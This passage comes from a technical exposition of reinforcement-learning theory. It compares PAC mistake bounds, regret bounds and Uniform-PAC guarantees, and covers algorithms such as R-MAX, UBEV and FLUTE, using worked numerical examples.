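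$$\Delta_k \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + Hp_k.$$

A policy whose probability $p_k$ of reaching an unknown pair is at most $\varepsilon/(2H)$ therefore has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. So every bad episode has $p_k > \varepsilon/(2H)$. In the running example with $\varepsilon = 1$, this is a chance of more than one in twenty.

Such visits are in limited supply. Each pair can absorb only $m$ of them before it becomes known, so an entire run contains at most $SAHm$. If every bad episode uses up at least one with probability above $\varepsilon/(2H)$, the expected number of bad episodes is at most

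$$\frac{SAHm}{\varepsilon/(2H)} = \frac{2SAH^2m}{\varepsilon}.$$

The same holds with high probability, up to a modest factor, because a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ will almost certainly show $k$ heads within a few times $k/p$ tosses. The proof doesn't require every pair to become known. Some pairs may be so hard to reach that they stay unknown forever, but the agent's policy rarely reaches them, so they have little effect on its performance. The agent also doesn't learn something from every bad episode. At level 1, up to nineteen in twenty bad episodes can end without reaching an unknown pair.

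What remains is the size of $m$. Errors add up over $H$ steps, so each pair may contribute at most $\varepsilon/(4H)$. A standard inequality for observed frequencies gives

$$m = \frac{8H^4\big(S\ln 2 + \ln(SAH/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

if the agent knows the rewards. The number of bad episodes is then of order $S^2AH^6/\varepsilon^3$ when $S$ is large. This agrees with the bound that Strehl and colleagues prove without resets, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $H$ and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.

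For the running example at level 1, $m$ is about 1.3 million visits, and the limit is about 13 billion bad episodes no matter how long the run lasts. The published regret bound for UCBVI-BF allows 295 billion bad episodes in the first trillion, and more as the run continues.

Waiting for $m$ visits makes these algorithms very slow in practice. Dann and colleagues tested several of them on random problems with $H=10$, three actions and as few as five states, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. MoRMax (a refinement of R-MAX), Delayed Q-learning and UCFH would not have changed their policy even once in ten million episodes. To see them learn at all, the experimenters cut the waiting periods by a factor of a thousand for the first two and a million for UCFH, which voids the guarantees. For the five-state problem, the formula above requires 86 million visits to a single pair.

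### How low the count can go

Later work improved the exponents. MoRMax has a bound of order $SAH^6/\varepsilon^2$ when Dann and colleagues convert it to episodes. No algorithm can get below the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ in every environment. Domingues and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that has a mistake bound and plays deterministic policies, there is an environment in which

$$N_\varepsilon \;>\; \frac{1}{6912}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

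with probability greater than $\delta$, provided that $\varepsilon\le H/24$ and $\delta \le 1/16$. If the transition law is the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$.

The environment is the one used to prove the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound on regret, with about $HSA$ combinations of step, leaf and action. The right combination raises the probability of reaching the good state by about $\varepsilon/H$, and detecting a difference that small takes roughly $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries of a combination. Testing every combination therefore takes about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ tries.

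The proof goes through policy identification. Suppose an algorithm had a smaller mistake bound $N$. Run it for $2N+1$ episodes and output the policy it played most often. Only one policy in this environment isn't bad, so the algorithm must have played it at least $N+1$ times, and the procedure finds it with probability $1-\delta$. But Domingues and colleagues have already shown that identification takes longer than $2N+1$ episodes here. (In other environments the most-played policy could be a bad one, because the good episodes might be spread over many different policies.)

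For nine states, five actions, ten steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 1,950 bad episodes that no algorithm can avoid. As with the lower bound on regret, these episodes are mild. Every wrong policy in this environment has a gap of exactly $2\varepsilon$, so each bad episode loses 0.2 out of a possible 10.

According to Tirinzoni and colleagues, some identification algorithms have sample complexity of order $(SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$. Playing the policy that such an algorithm returns in every later episode gives a mistake bound of the same order.

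### What the count leaves out

A mistake bound limits the number of episodes whose gap exceeds a chosen level $\varepsilon$. Strehl and colleagues say that their definition doesn't restrict when the algorithm acts poorly, or how poorly. In the running example, $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ gives a bound of 50,000 bad episodes at level 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound allows all 50,000 to have a gap of 10, the worst the setting permits, and the infinitely many other episodes to each have a gap of exactly 1.

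The first possibility is a worst case that a given algorithm may never approach. The second is closer to the behavior of many PAC algorithms, which stop learning by design. R-MAX, for example, uses only the first $m$ visits to each state-action pair. Once the pairs that matter are known, its policy never changes, however much more data the agent sees.

Suppose a problem has one state, one step and two actions, each of which pays either 0 or 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, R-MAX needs about 880 tries of each action to estimate both averages to within 0.05. If the true averages are 0.51 and 0.49, the worse action has the higher observed average after those tries in about one run in five, and the agent then plays it forever. It loses 0.02 per episode, or 20,000 over a million episodes, but none of these episodes counts as a mistake under the guarantee because 0.02 is less than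 $\varepsilon$.

Stopping makes the proof simpler. If the agent estimates each of the $SAH$ pairs only once, the proof can divide $\delta$ equally among them. The proof for an agent that re-estimates forever needs error margins that hold for infinitely many estimates at once. Early proofs avoided this by having the agent discard the extra data.

### From a count to a regret bound

In a run where the mistake bound $N$ holds, at most $N$ episodes have a gap between $\varepsilon$ and $H$, and the others have a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. After $T \ge N$ episodes, therefore,

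$$R(T) \;\le\; NH + (T-N)\,\varepsilon.$$

This regret is again the area under the profile of counts. The profile is at most $N$ above level $\varepsilon$, but the bound doesn't limit it below that level, so it can reach $T$ there. A learner that plays the worst policy $N$ times and then always plays a policy with gap $\varepsilon$ satisfies the mistake bound and has exactly this regret.

With $\varepsilon$ fixed, the second term grows in proportion to $T$, so a mistake bound at a single value of $\varepsilon$ can't rule out linear regret. Dann and colleagues prove this in part (b) of their Theorem 2.

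A user who knows $T$ in advance can do better by choosing $\varepsilon$ to suit it. Suppose the mistake bound is $N = C/\varepsilon^2$. The regret is then at most $CH/\varepsilon^2 + T\varepsilon$. A small $\varepsilon$ makes the first term large and a large $\varepsilon$ the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\varepsilon = \Big(\frac{2CH}{T}\Big)^{1/3}, \qquad R(T) \le \frac{3}{2}\,(2CH)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

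No other choice of $\varepsilon$ improves the exponent. The learner just described has regret $T\varepsilon + C(H-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ once $T \ge N$. For $\varepsilon \le H/2$ this is at least $T\varepsilon + CH/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which is never below $\tfrac{3}{2}(CH)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For $\varepsilon$ above $H/2$, or for runs shorter than $N$, the regret grows in proportion to $T$. This is part (a) of the theorem. (The printed proof places the best $T$ for a given $\varepsilon$ at $C(H-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^3$, which is missing a factor of 2.)

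With $C = SAH^3 = 50{,}000$ and $H=10$, the numbers are as follows.

| Episodes | Best $\varepsilon$ | Bad episodes permitted at that level | Regret permitted | Regret permitted with $\varepsilon=1$ throughout | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1 | 50,000 | 1.45 million | 1.45 million | 0.22 million |
| $10^9$ | 0.1 | 5 million | 150 million | 1,000 million | 7.1 million |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01 | 500 million | 15 billion | 1,000 billion | 0.22 billion |

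Even with the best possible $\varepsilon$, the count allows regret of 6 times the $\sqrt{T}$ rate after a million episodes and 67 times after a trillion. Each row also needs a different run, because an algorithm that stops learning at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would have to start learning again to switch to 0.01. If the run continues past the planned $T$, regret may grow by $\varepsilon$ in every further episode.

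### From a regret bound to a good final policy

The conversion in the other direction depends on which PAC guarantee one wants. For policy identification it is simple. Let a learner play $T$ episodes, then pick one of them uniformly at random and output the policy $\hat\pi$ it played in that episode. The gap of $\hat\pi$ is, on average, the average of all the gaps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho^\star - \rho^{\hat\pi}\big] = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Delta_k\Big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{T}.$$

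Theorists call this online-to-batch conversion. If expected regret is at most $c\sqrt{T}$, then $T = c^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for an expected gap of $\varepsilon$. For a learner with regret of about $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, which is the best possible order for identification.

Jamieson turns an expected gap into a PAC guarantee by running the algorithm several times. By Markov's inequality, the gap of $\hat\pi$ exceeds twice its expected value with probability at most $1/2$. With $\lceil\log_2(1/\delta)\rceil$ independent runs, the probability that every run's gap exceeds this threshold is at most $\delta$, and the user can test the resulting policies and keep the best.

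Suppose a learner in the running example has an expected regret of 224,000 after a million episodes, so the expected gap is 0.22. The probability that five independent runs all produce policies with gaps above 0.45 is at most 1/32, or about 3%. Testing each of the five policies for 126,000 episodes estimates every expected return to within 0.05, with less than a 2% chance of error. The user then chooses the policy with the highest estimate. After 5.6 million episodes in total, this policy has a gap of at most 0.55, with 95% confidence.

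The conversion is less useful when the regret bound depends on the environment's action gaps. Tirinzoni and colleagues construct an environment in which converting such a bound appears to give a number of episodes lower than any identification algorithm can achieve. They also explain why low regret and fast identification can conflict. To confirm that it has found a near-optimal policy, an agent has to check parts of the environment that are hard to reach, and the quickest way to reach them may be to follow a policy with a very low reward, which an agent that keeps its regret low would avoid. The fastest way to find a good final policy can therefore involve more bad episodes than necessary, and the definition of policy identification doesn't penalise them.

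### Why regret still gives no count

Random selection works because the probability of drawing a bad policy equals the share of bad episodes. If the regret is at most $F(T)$ with probability $1-\delta$, the chance of outputting a policy with a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta + F(T)/(\varepsilon T)$. With a square-root bound, the second term goes to zero as $T$ grows, even though the number of bad episodes the bound permits keeps rising. The learner that plays a bad policy only in square-numbered episodes never stops playing it, but a random draw picks that policy with probability one in a thousand after a million episodes and one in a million after a trillion.

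Steier writes that tight enough regret analyses "can be converted back to PAC guarantees" and calls the link bidirectional. This is true of policy identification, which is how Steier defines PAC. But the remark is about Uniform-PAC, a stronger kind of mistake bound that limits the number of bad episodes at every level at once. Part (c) of the same theorem shows that the remark is wrong for mistake bounds, however tight the regret analysis, unless the regret bound stops growing.

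The user can get around this by changing the learner so that it stops learning after the 5.6 million episodes above and plays the selected policy forever. With 95% confidence, this procedure has at most 5.6 million bad episodes at level 0.55, because all of them fall in the training period. But the agent may lose up to 0.55 in every later episode, so its regret may grow in proportion to $T$.

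## What changes when the count holds at every level at once?

The user of a PAC mistake bound must choose $\varepsilon$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the loss allowed in every episode but weakens the limit on severe episodes. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the agent may lose 1 in every episode forever. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ reduces that loss to 0.1, but a count proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ then permits a hundred times as many bad episodes, all of which may have the worst possible gap.

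Uniform-PAC removes the choice. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm Uniform-PAC if one formula $F$ limits the number of bad episodes at every level in the same run:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{there is an } \varepsilon>0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(S,A,H,1/\varepsilon,\log(1/\delta))\big) \le \delta,$$

where $F$ is polynomial in all its arguments. The words "there is an $\varepsilon$" stand inside the probability, and that is the whole difference from PAC. If an algorithm had separate mistake bounds at levels 1, 0.1 and 0.01, each with a 5% failure probability, up to 15% of runs could break at least one of them. Under Uniform-PAC with $\delta=0.05$, at least 95% of runs respect the limit at these three levels and at all others. The algorithm never receives $\varepsilon$ as an input.

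When the count holds at every level at once, the algorithm has a PAC mistake bound at every $\varepsilon$ with the same $F$ and the same $\delta$, because any run that breaks the limit at one particular level is already among the runs that break it at some level.

The agent also converges to optimal play. In a run where the guarantee holds, only finitely many gaps exceed a given $\varepsilon$, so from some episode on, every gap is at most $\varepsilon$. Since this holds for every $\varepsilon$, $\Delta_k$ tends to zero. The guarantee doesn't limit how late the last gap above $\varepsilon$ comes. Neither of the earlier problem cases satisfies the guarantee. The learner that plays a policy of gap 1 in square-numbered episodes has infinitely many bad episodes at level 0.5, and the R-MAX agent that settles on an action 0.02 worse than the best has infinitely many at level 0.01.

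### Regret as the area under the count

The third consequence is a regret bound. Regret is the area under the profile of counts, and among the first $T$ episodes there can't be more than $T$ bad ones. In every run where the guarantee holds,

$$R(T) = \int_0^H N_\varepsilon(T)\,d\varepsilon \;\le\; \int_0^H \min\{T, F(\varepsilon)\}\,d\varepsilon .$$

Take $F(\varepsilon) = C/\varepsilon^2$. The two terms in the minimum are equal at $\varepsilon_T = \sqrt{C/T}$. Below that level the limit is $T$, and above it the limit is $C/\varepsilon^2$. For $T \ge C/H^2$ this gives

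$$R(T) \le T\varepsilon_T + \int_{\varepsilon_T}^{H}\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\,d\varepsilon = \sqrt{CT} + C\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{C}} - \frac{1}{H}\Big) = 2\sqrt{CT} - \frac{C}{H}.$$

Steier states the same integral, up to a constant, but incorrectly explains it by saying that each bad episode at level $\varepsilon$ has regret at most $\varepsilon$. By definition, such an episode has regret greater than $\varepsilon$. The integral is still correct because each level contributes only a strip of height $d\varepsilon$ to the area.

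A mistake bound at a single level gave regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at best, because the conversion had to assume a regret of $H$ for every episode it counted. Here most of the counted episodes have small gaps, and the integral adds only those gaps to the regret. With the smallest possible count, of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, the conversion gives a regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, which matches the lower bound for any algorithm, so nothing is lost in the rate. Theorem 3 of Dann and colleagues covers counts of the form $C_1/\varepsilon + C_2/\varepsilon^2$ with extra logarithms, and gives a regret of $\sqrt{C_2T} + \max\{C_1,C_2\}$ up to logarithms. The $1/\varepsilon$ part adds only about $C_1\ln(H/\varepsilon_T)$.

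Suppose $C = 10^6$ and $H = 10$. This $C$ is of a realistic order if one ignores constants, since $SAH^4$ is half a million in the running example. The regret is at most 19.9 million after $10^8$ episodes and just under 200 million after $10^{10}$. The next table compares what three statements permit: this regret bound without the count behind it, a PAC mistake bound with the same $C$ at $\varepsilon = 1$ only, and the Uniform-PAC count itself.

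| Permitted episodes | Regret bound alone, $T=10^8$ | Regret bound alone, $T=10^{10}$ | PAC at $\varepsilon=1$, unlimited run | Uniform-PAC, unlimited run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap of 10 (worst possible) | 2 million | 20 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| gap above 1 | 20 million | 200 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| gap above 0.1 | all | 2 billion | no limit | 100 million |

The top row matters most to someone who is responsible for each episode. After $10^{10}$ episodes, the regret bound allows 2,000 times as many of the worst episodes as the count it was derived from. The PAC bound allows a hundred times as many as Uniform-PAC, although both allow the same number at level 1. The PAC bound's regret is also much worse, at 109 million after $10^8$ episodes and 10 billion after $10^{10}$.

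If all the episodes of an unlimited run are sorted from worst to best, the count also implies that the $j$-th worst has a gap of at most $\sqrt{C/j}$. If its gap were larger, there would be at least $j$ bad episodes at some level above $\sqrt{C/j}$, where the count allows fewer than $j$. In the example, the 40,000th worst episode has a gap of at most 5, the millionth at most 1, and the hundred-millionth at most 0.1. Even in a run that reaches all these limits, the 40,000 worst episodes account for only 300,000 of the 19.9 million units of regret in $10^8$ episodes.

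The count still allows ten thousand episodes of the worst possible kind, which is a lot, and they can happen at any time. The count is also based on expected returns, so it doesn't limit how often a good policy has a disastrous outcome.

### Confidence widths that depend only on an action's own visits

Neither UCBVI nor R-MAX is Uniform-PAC. UCBVI's widths contain the logarithm of elapsed time, so it eventually returns to every bad action, while R-MAX stops learning. To avoid both faults, an agent has to keep learning from new data forever, and an action's width must not grow while the agent isn't taking it.

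The difficulty is that the widths must then hold for infinitely many sample sizes. A 95% margin of error around an average of $n$ observations holds with probability 95% for each $n$ separately. But anyone who keeps adding observations and checking the margin will almost surely see it fail at some point. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem of probability, describes how far the average strays. For independent observations with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error comes arbitrarily close to

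$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln n}{n}}$$

infinitely often, and exceeds any larger multiple of this only finitely often. A margin of a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$ therefore fails sooner or later. Dann and colleagues point out that this is why older PAC algorithms don't become Uniform-PAC when one simply switches off their stopping rule.

One remedy is to divide the failure probability in proportion to $1/n^2$, as is done for regret bounds that hold at every $T$. The margin then contains $2\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)$. This is already enough for Uniform-PAC, although Dann and colleagues knew of no algorithm that used it.

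A better way is to group the sample sizes into blocks that double in length, such as 1, 2 to 3, and 4 to 7. Averages within a block share most of their data, so a bound that covers the whole block is only a little looser than a bound for one sample size. About $\log_2 n$ blocks are enough to reach $n$, and sharing $\delta$ among them replaces $2\ln n$ with about $2\ln\ln n$. For a million visits, this lowers the term from 27.6 to 5.3.

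In the earlier example with two actions, one of which earns 0.5 less than the other, an agent with the $\log k$ width never stopped trying the worse action. With $\delta = 0.05$, the width that Dann and colleagues use is

$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln n + \ln 720}{n}}$$

for this problem. It falls below 0.5 after 37 tries and stays there, however long the run lasts. The observed average of the worse action may be too high, but by no more than $\phi$ as long as the widths hold. The agent therefore tries that action only while $2\phi$ is at least 0.5, which allows at most 158 tries in an unlimited run.

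### UBEV

Dann and colleagues built these widths into an algorithm called UBEV (upper bounding the expected next state value). It keeps three statistics for each state, action and step: the number of visits $n$, the total reward collected there, and how often each next state followed. Before each episode it calculates

$$\phi(s,a,h) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln\max\{e,n\} + \ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}}$$

and plans backwards from the last step with

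$$\tilde Q_h(s,a) = \min\{1,\ \hat r + \phi\} + \min\Big\{\max_{s'}\tilde V_{h+1}(s'),\ \sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a,h)\tilde V_{h+1}(s') + (H-h)\phi\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the average observed reward and $\tilde V_h(s) = \max_a \tilde Q_h(s,a)$. The first minimum is an optimistic reward, and the second is an optimistic value for the rest of the episode, where at most $H-h$ units of reward remain. Like UCBVI, UBEV replans after every episode, whereas many older algorithms replan only when some visit count has doubled.

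UBEV's widths are distinctive because they depend only on $n$. They aren't especially narrow. In the running example, $\phi$ falls below 1 after 15 visits, but the reward and value bonuses at the first step still total 0.41 after 10,000 visits. After the same number of visits, the simple UCBVI bonus for a run of a million planned episodes is 0.34.

In a simplified version of the counting argument, if the widths hold, the gap in an episode is at most a sum of $H$ terms, one for each step. Each term is about $\sqrt{B/n}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier visits to the pair (a state and action at a given step) and $B$ is about $SH^2\,(\ln\ln n + \ln(SAH/\delta))$. The factor $S$ appears because the agent has to estimate the probabilities of $S$ possible next states.

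Look only at the bad episodes at level $\varepsilon$, and suppose there have been $m$ of them so far. They contain $Hm$ visits to pairs. At the $j$-th of these visits to a given pair, the agent has already been there at least $j-1$ times, perhaps far more often in good episodes, so the term is at most about $\sqrt{B/j}$. With $m_p$ such visits to pair $p$, the terms for that pair add up to at most $2\sqrt{Bm_p}$. The total over all $SAH$ pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives

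$$m\varepsilon \;\le\; 2\sqrt{B\cdot SAH\cdot Hm}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \;\le\; \frac{4SAH^2B}{\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{4S^2AH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\times(\text{logarithms}).$$

The step from $n$ to $j$ needs a width that only shrinks as visits accumulate. $B$ grows slightly with $n$, but the width still shrinks because $\ln\ln n/n$ falls. If $B$ contained $\log T$ instead of $\ln\ln n$, the same calculation would give a limit that rises with $T$.

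The full proof also has to deal with pairs the agent rarely reaches, for which the number of visits is unreliable. Dann and colleagues set aside pairs that the current policy reaches with probability below $\varepsilon/(3H^2S)$, because together they add at most $\varepsilon/3$ to the gap. Their theorem limits the number of bad episodes, with probability $1-\delta$ and for all $\varepsilon$ at once, to the order of

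$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{1+\varepsilon S^2A,\; S\}$$

up to logarithms. For very small $\varepsilon$ the minimum is close to 1, and the bound is then only a factor of $H$ above the smallest possible count. In the running example, this sharper form helps only below level 0.018. At ordinary levels the minimum is $S$, and the count is of order 5 million at level 1, against 50,000 for the best possible order.

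The constants are also large. The bound in the paper's appendix multiplies $SAH^4$ by $576(S+4)$, which gives 4 billion bad episodes at level 1 before any logarithms. The bound scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it is still about 40 million episodes for a gap of 10. Like the published regret bounds, the theorem shows that the number is finite and how it scales, but a hospital couldn't use it as a forecast.

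Converting the sharper form of the count gives a regret bound of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT} + H^4S^3A^2$. The printed theorem has $H^2$ in the second term, but the $1/\varepsilon$ part of the count has a factor of $H^4$. The first term is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ above the lower bound. The second term is 250 million in the running example, so the cruder form, which gives $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$, yields the better bound for about the first 27 billion episodes.

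### The experiment

Dann and colleagues compared UBEV with eight or so other optimistic algorithms on the random test problems where several PAC algorithms had barely learned. These problems had 5, 50 or 200 states, three actions and ten steps. Each action tended to lead to a small number of next states. About 85% of the rewards were zero, and the rest were random numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers gave every algorithm the rewards, ran it for up to 10 million episodes, and plotted the expected return of its current policy, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

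The experimenters gave the competing algorithms some help. Most of these algorithms came from settings without time-dependent transitions, and the experimenters adapted them without rederiving every constant, choosing the smaller constant when in doubt. They also replaced the worst-case range of future rewards in the confidence widths with the observed range and cut the waiting periods of three algorithms.

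UBEV learned significantly faster than the version of UCBVI that Dann and colleagues consider almost identical except for the width. They attribute the difference to the slower growth of the iterated logarithm. Constants probably contributed too, because in the running example a UCBVI width with small constants is no larger than UBEV's after a million episodes.

The published curves show average returns from a single run in each environment, though reruns with other random seeds looked similar. The experimenters didn't count bad episodes at different levels, so the experiment is evidence that UBEV learns quickly on problems of this kind, but only indirect evidence of how many severe episodes it has.

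### Environments too large for a table

UBEV needs a separate visit count for every state-action pair, which is impractical when there are millions of states. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) extended Uniform-PAC to environments where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of each state-action pair.

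Here each observation gives some information about every action with similar features, so the usual algorithms fit one regression to all the data instead of relying on separate visit counts for each action. The resulting width contains $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of observations so far, which causes the same problem as before.

He et al. solve this by dividing the data into levels. An observation is stored at level $l$ only if the data already there leave an uncertainty of more than $2^{-l}$ about it. Otherwise it moves up to the next level. Each stored observation reduces the remaining uncertainty, so level $l$ can hold only about $4^l$ of them, up to factors that depend on $d$ and $l$. The margin of error at each level therefore depends on $l$ and not on the length of the run. The agent calculates an optimistic value from each level and uses the lowest.

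With one-step episodes, the count follows in a few lines. Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, set it out for a version in which the uncertainty is the full width of the confidence interval. The gap is then at most the width at every level. Choose $l_0$ so that $2^{-l_0} < \varepsilon \le 2^{-(l_0-1)}$. If an observation passes level $l_0$, its width there was at most $2^{-l_0}$, so its gap is below $\varepsilon$. All the bad episodes are therefore in levels 1 to $l_0$, and the capacity of those levels is about

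$$\sum_{l=1}^{l_0}4^l \;\le\; \frac{4}{3}\cdot 4^{l_0} \;\le\; \frac{16}{3\varepsilon^2}$$

times the factors left out above. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $l_0$ is 4.

For episodes of $H$ steps and $d$ features, He and colleagues' algorithm, FLUTE, has a bound of order $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ on the count, up to logarithms. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, so $d=50$ in the running example. Ignoring constants, FLUTE's bound at level 1 is then 12.5 billion, compared with 5 million for UBEV. With five features, it would be 12.5 million. Because the number of states doesn't appear in the bound, the result is useful when a few features describe a very large environment. The regret bound that follows from it is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ worse than that of the standard algorithm for this setting, but the standard algorithm isn't Uniform-PAC.

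Wu and colleagues go beyond linear models. Their agent knows a class of possible transition laws that contains the true one, and the count depends on two measures of how rich the class is. One, $d_K$, reflects how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class. The other, $d_E$, is the eluder dimension: the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each is still a surprise after the earlier ones, meaning that two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and yet differ noticeably on the new one. The number of bad episodes is of order

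$$\frac{H^3d_Kd_E}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to a logarithm, and the implied regret matches the earlier bound for the same setting. Finding the most optimistic model in such a class can be computationally hard, however. For some still broader classes the method doesn't carry over directly, because sorting an episode into a level requires an expected error that the agent can't calculate from one sample.

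### Imperfect models and the error floor

All these results assume that the model class contains the true model. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) allows for a small error. It assumes that for every policy, a linear function of $d$ features predicts the expected remaining reward to within $\kappa$. Rewards and starting states may be random, but the current state and action must determine the next state.

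The agent in Frozen Policy Iteration learns from the total reward that followed an action. Such data normally go out of date when the policy changes. To avoid this, the algorithm fixes the agent's choice in a state once the data cover every action worth considering there. It also uses only the part of an episode after which all choices were already fixed. This requires deterministic transitions, because if transitions were random, one episode wouldn't show that the other possible continuations were well explored.

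With probability $1-\delta$, for all $\varepsilon>0$ at once,

$$N_{\varepsilon+\varepsilon_0} \le \tilde O\Big(\frac{d^2H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\Big), \qquad \varepsilon_0 = c\,\sqrt{d}\,H^2\kappa\log\frac{H}{\kappa},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant and $\tilde O$ hides logarithms. The bound never counts an episode with a gap below the floor $\varepsilon_0$. The agent may have such a gap in every episode, so it needn't converge to optimal play, and the regret bound contains a term that grows in proportion to $T$.

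The floor $\varepsilon_0$ can be high. With $d=10$, $H=10$ and predictions accurate to 0.001 (one part in 10,000 of the maximum return), it is about 2.9 times $c$, on a scale where the worst possible gap is 10. Lowering it to 0.1 times $c$ would require predictions accurate to about 0.000025. Covering every level here also raises the count by a factor of $H^2$. For a single accuracy fixed in advance, a simpler version of the algorithm has a count of order $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Ke and colleagues attribute the extra factor to the need to keep the best action available at every accuracy level.

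### When suboptimal episodes run out

In a finite environment with a perfect model, a Uniform-PAC agent that always plays deterministic policies, as UBEV does, has only finitely many suboptimal episodes. This holds even though the count $C/\varepsilon^2$ goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the suboptimal ones have a smallest gap, $\Delta_{\min}$. Every suboptimal episode has a gap of at least $\Delta_{\min}$, so there are at most $C/\Delta_{\min}^2$ of them, and after the last one the agent always plays optimally.

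The regret then stops growing too. Below $\Delta_{\min}$ the count stays at its value for $\Delta_{\min}$, so the area under the profile is at most

$$\Delta_{\min}\cdot\frac{C}{\Delta_{\min}^2} + \int_{\Delta_{\min}}^{H}\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{2C}{\Delta_{\min}} - \frac{C}{H}$$

for every $T$. With $C=10^6$, $H=10$ and $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$, there are at most 100 million suboptimal episodes, and the regret never exceeds 19.9 million. That is the limit calculated earlier for $T=10^8$, and with this smallest gap it also applies at $10^{10}$ episodes and beyond. Theorists call this constant regret. The $\log T$ lower bound doesn't rule it out, because that bound concerns expected regret.

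A finite limit on suboptimal episodes can still be very large. $\Delta_{\min}$ is a gap between whole policies, and it can be much smaller than any action gap. If a policy makes a mistake that lowers its expected return by 0.5 in a state it reaches once in a hundred episodes, its gap is 0.005. If that is the smallest gap, the limit is 40 billion episodes. In an environment with infinitely many states, there may be no smallest positive gap, so a theorem has to assume one.

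Zhang and He (2024), in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, do this for environments with linear features. Their algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, has with high probability a total regret of order

$$\frac{d^3H^5}{g_{\min}}$$

up to logarithms, however many episodes it plays, where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest positive action gap. Dividing this regret bound by $\varepsilon$ turns it into a limit on bad episodes at every level at once. That limit grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, so it is better than FLUTE's at levels below $g_{\min}$ and worse above.

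The linear model may be slightly wrong, provided the error is below about $g_{\min}/(\sqrt{d}H^2)$. With ten features, ten steps and a smallest action gap of 0.5, that is about 0.0016, ignoring logarithms and constants. The same factor $\sqrt{d}H^2$ multiplies the model error in the floor of Frozen Policy Iteration. That floor is harmless too if it is below the smallest gap that any suboptimal policy can have, because the count then includes every suboptimal episode.

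## How late can a bad episode come, and can it be recognised beforehand?

Uniform-PAC limits how many bad episodes a learner has, but not when they happen. Suppose a learner plays an optimal policy in every episode except episode one billion, where it plays the worst policy. It has only one bad episode, fewer than any theorem guarantees, but that episode comes without warning. A clinic would want a date after which bad episodes no longer happen or, failing that, a warning before each one.

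### A limit on every single episode

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, provide the date. Their guarantee requires a function $F$ that limits the gap of every episode in the same run:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\Delta_k \le F(\delta,k)\ \text{for every } k\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $F$ is a power of $\log(1/\delta)$ times a power of $\log k$, divided by a power of $k$. "Last iterate" is a term from optimisation for the newest solution an algorithm has produced, as opposed to an average over all of them. (The definition lets the power of $k$ be zero, but a limit that never shrinks is of no use here.)

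If $F = \sqrt{C/k}$, with $C=10^6$ and $H=10$, gaps above 5 can occur only in the first 40,000 episodes, gaps above 1 only in the first million, and gaps above 0.1 only in the first 100 million. A Uniform-PAC count of $C/\varepsilon^2$ limits the number of such episodes to the same figures but doesn't limit when they occur.

The new guarantee implies Uniform-PAC because $F$ falls below $\varepsilon$ at some episode and stays there. All bad episodes at level $\varepsilon$ come earlier, so their number is at most that episode's index. Liu and colleagues show that if $F$ is proportional to $k^{-\kappa}$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the number of bad episodes is of order $\varepsilon^{-1/\kappa}$ and the regret is of order $T^{1-\kappa}$, up to logarithmic factors.

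No $F$ that holds in every environment can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$. If the gaps were at most $k^{-1/2-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$, they would add up to a regret of order $T^{1/2-\alpha}$, which contradicts the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for individual rounds. In a family of problems whose actions differ only slightly, any learner's average probability of choosing a suboptimal action stays above a fixed constant in every round until the learner has had enough rounds to detect the difference.

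### Discarding actions for good

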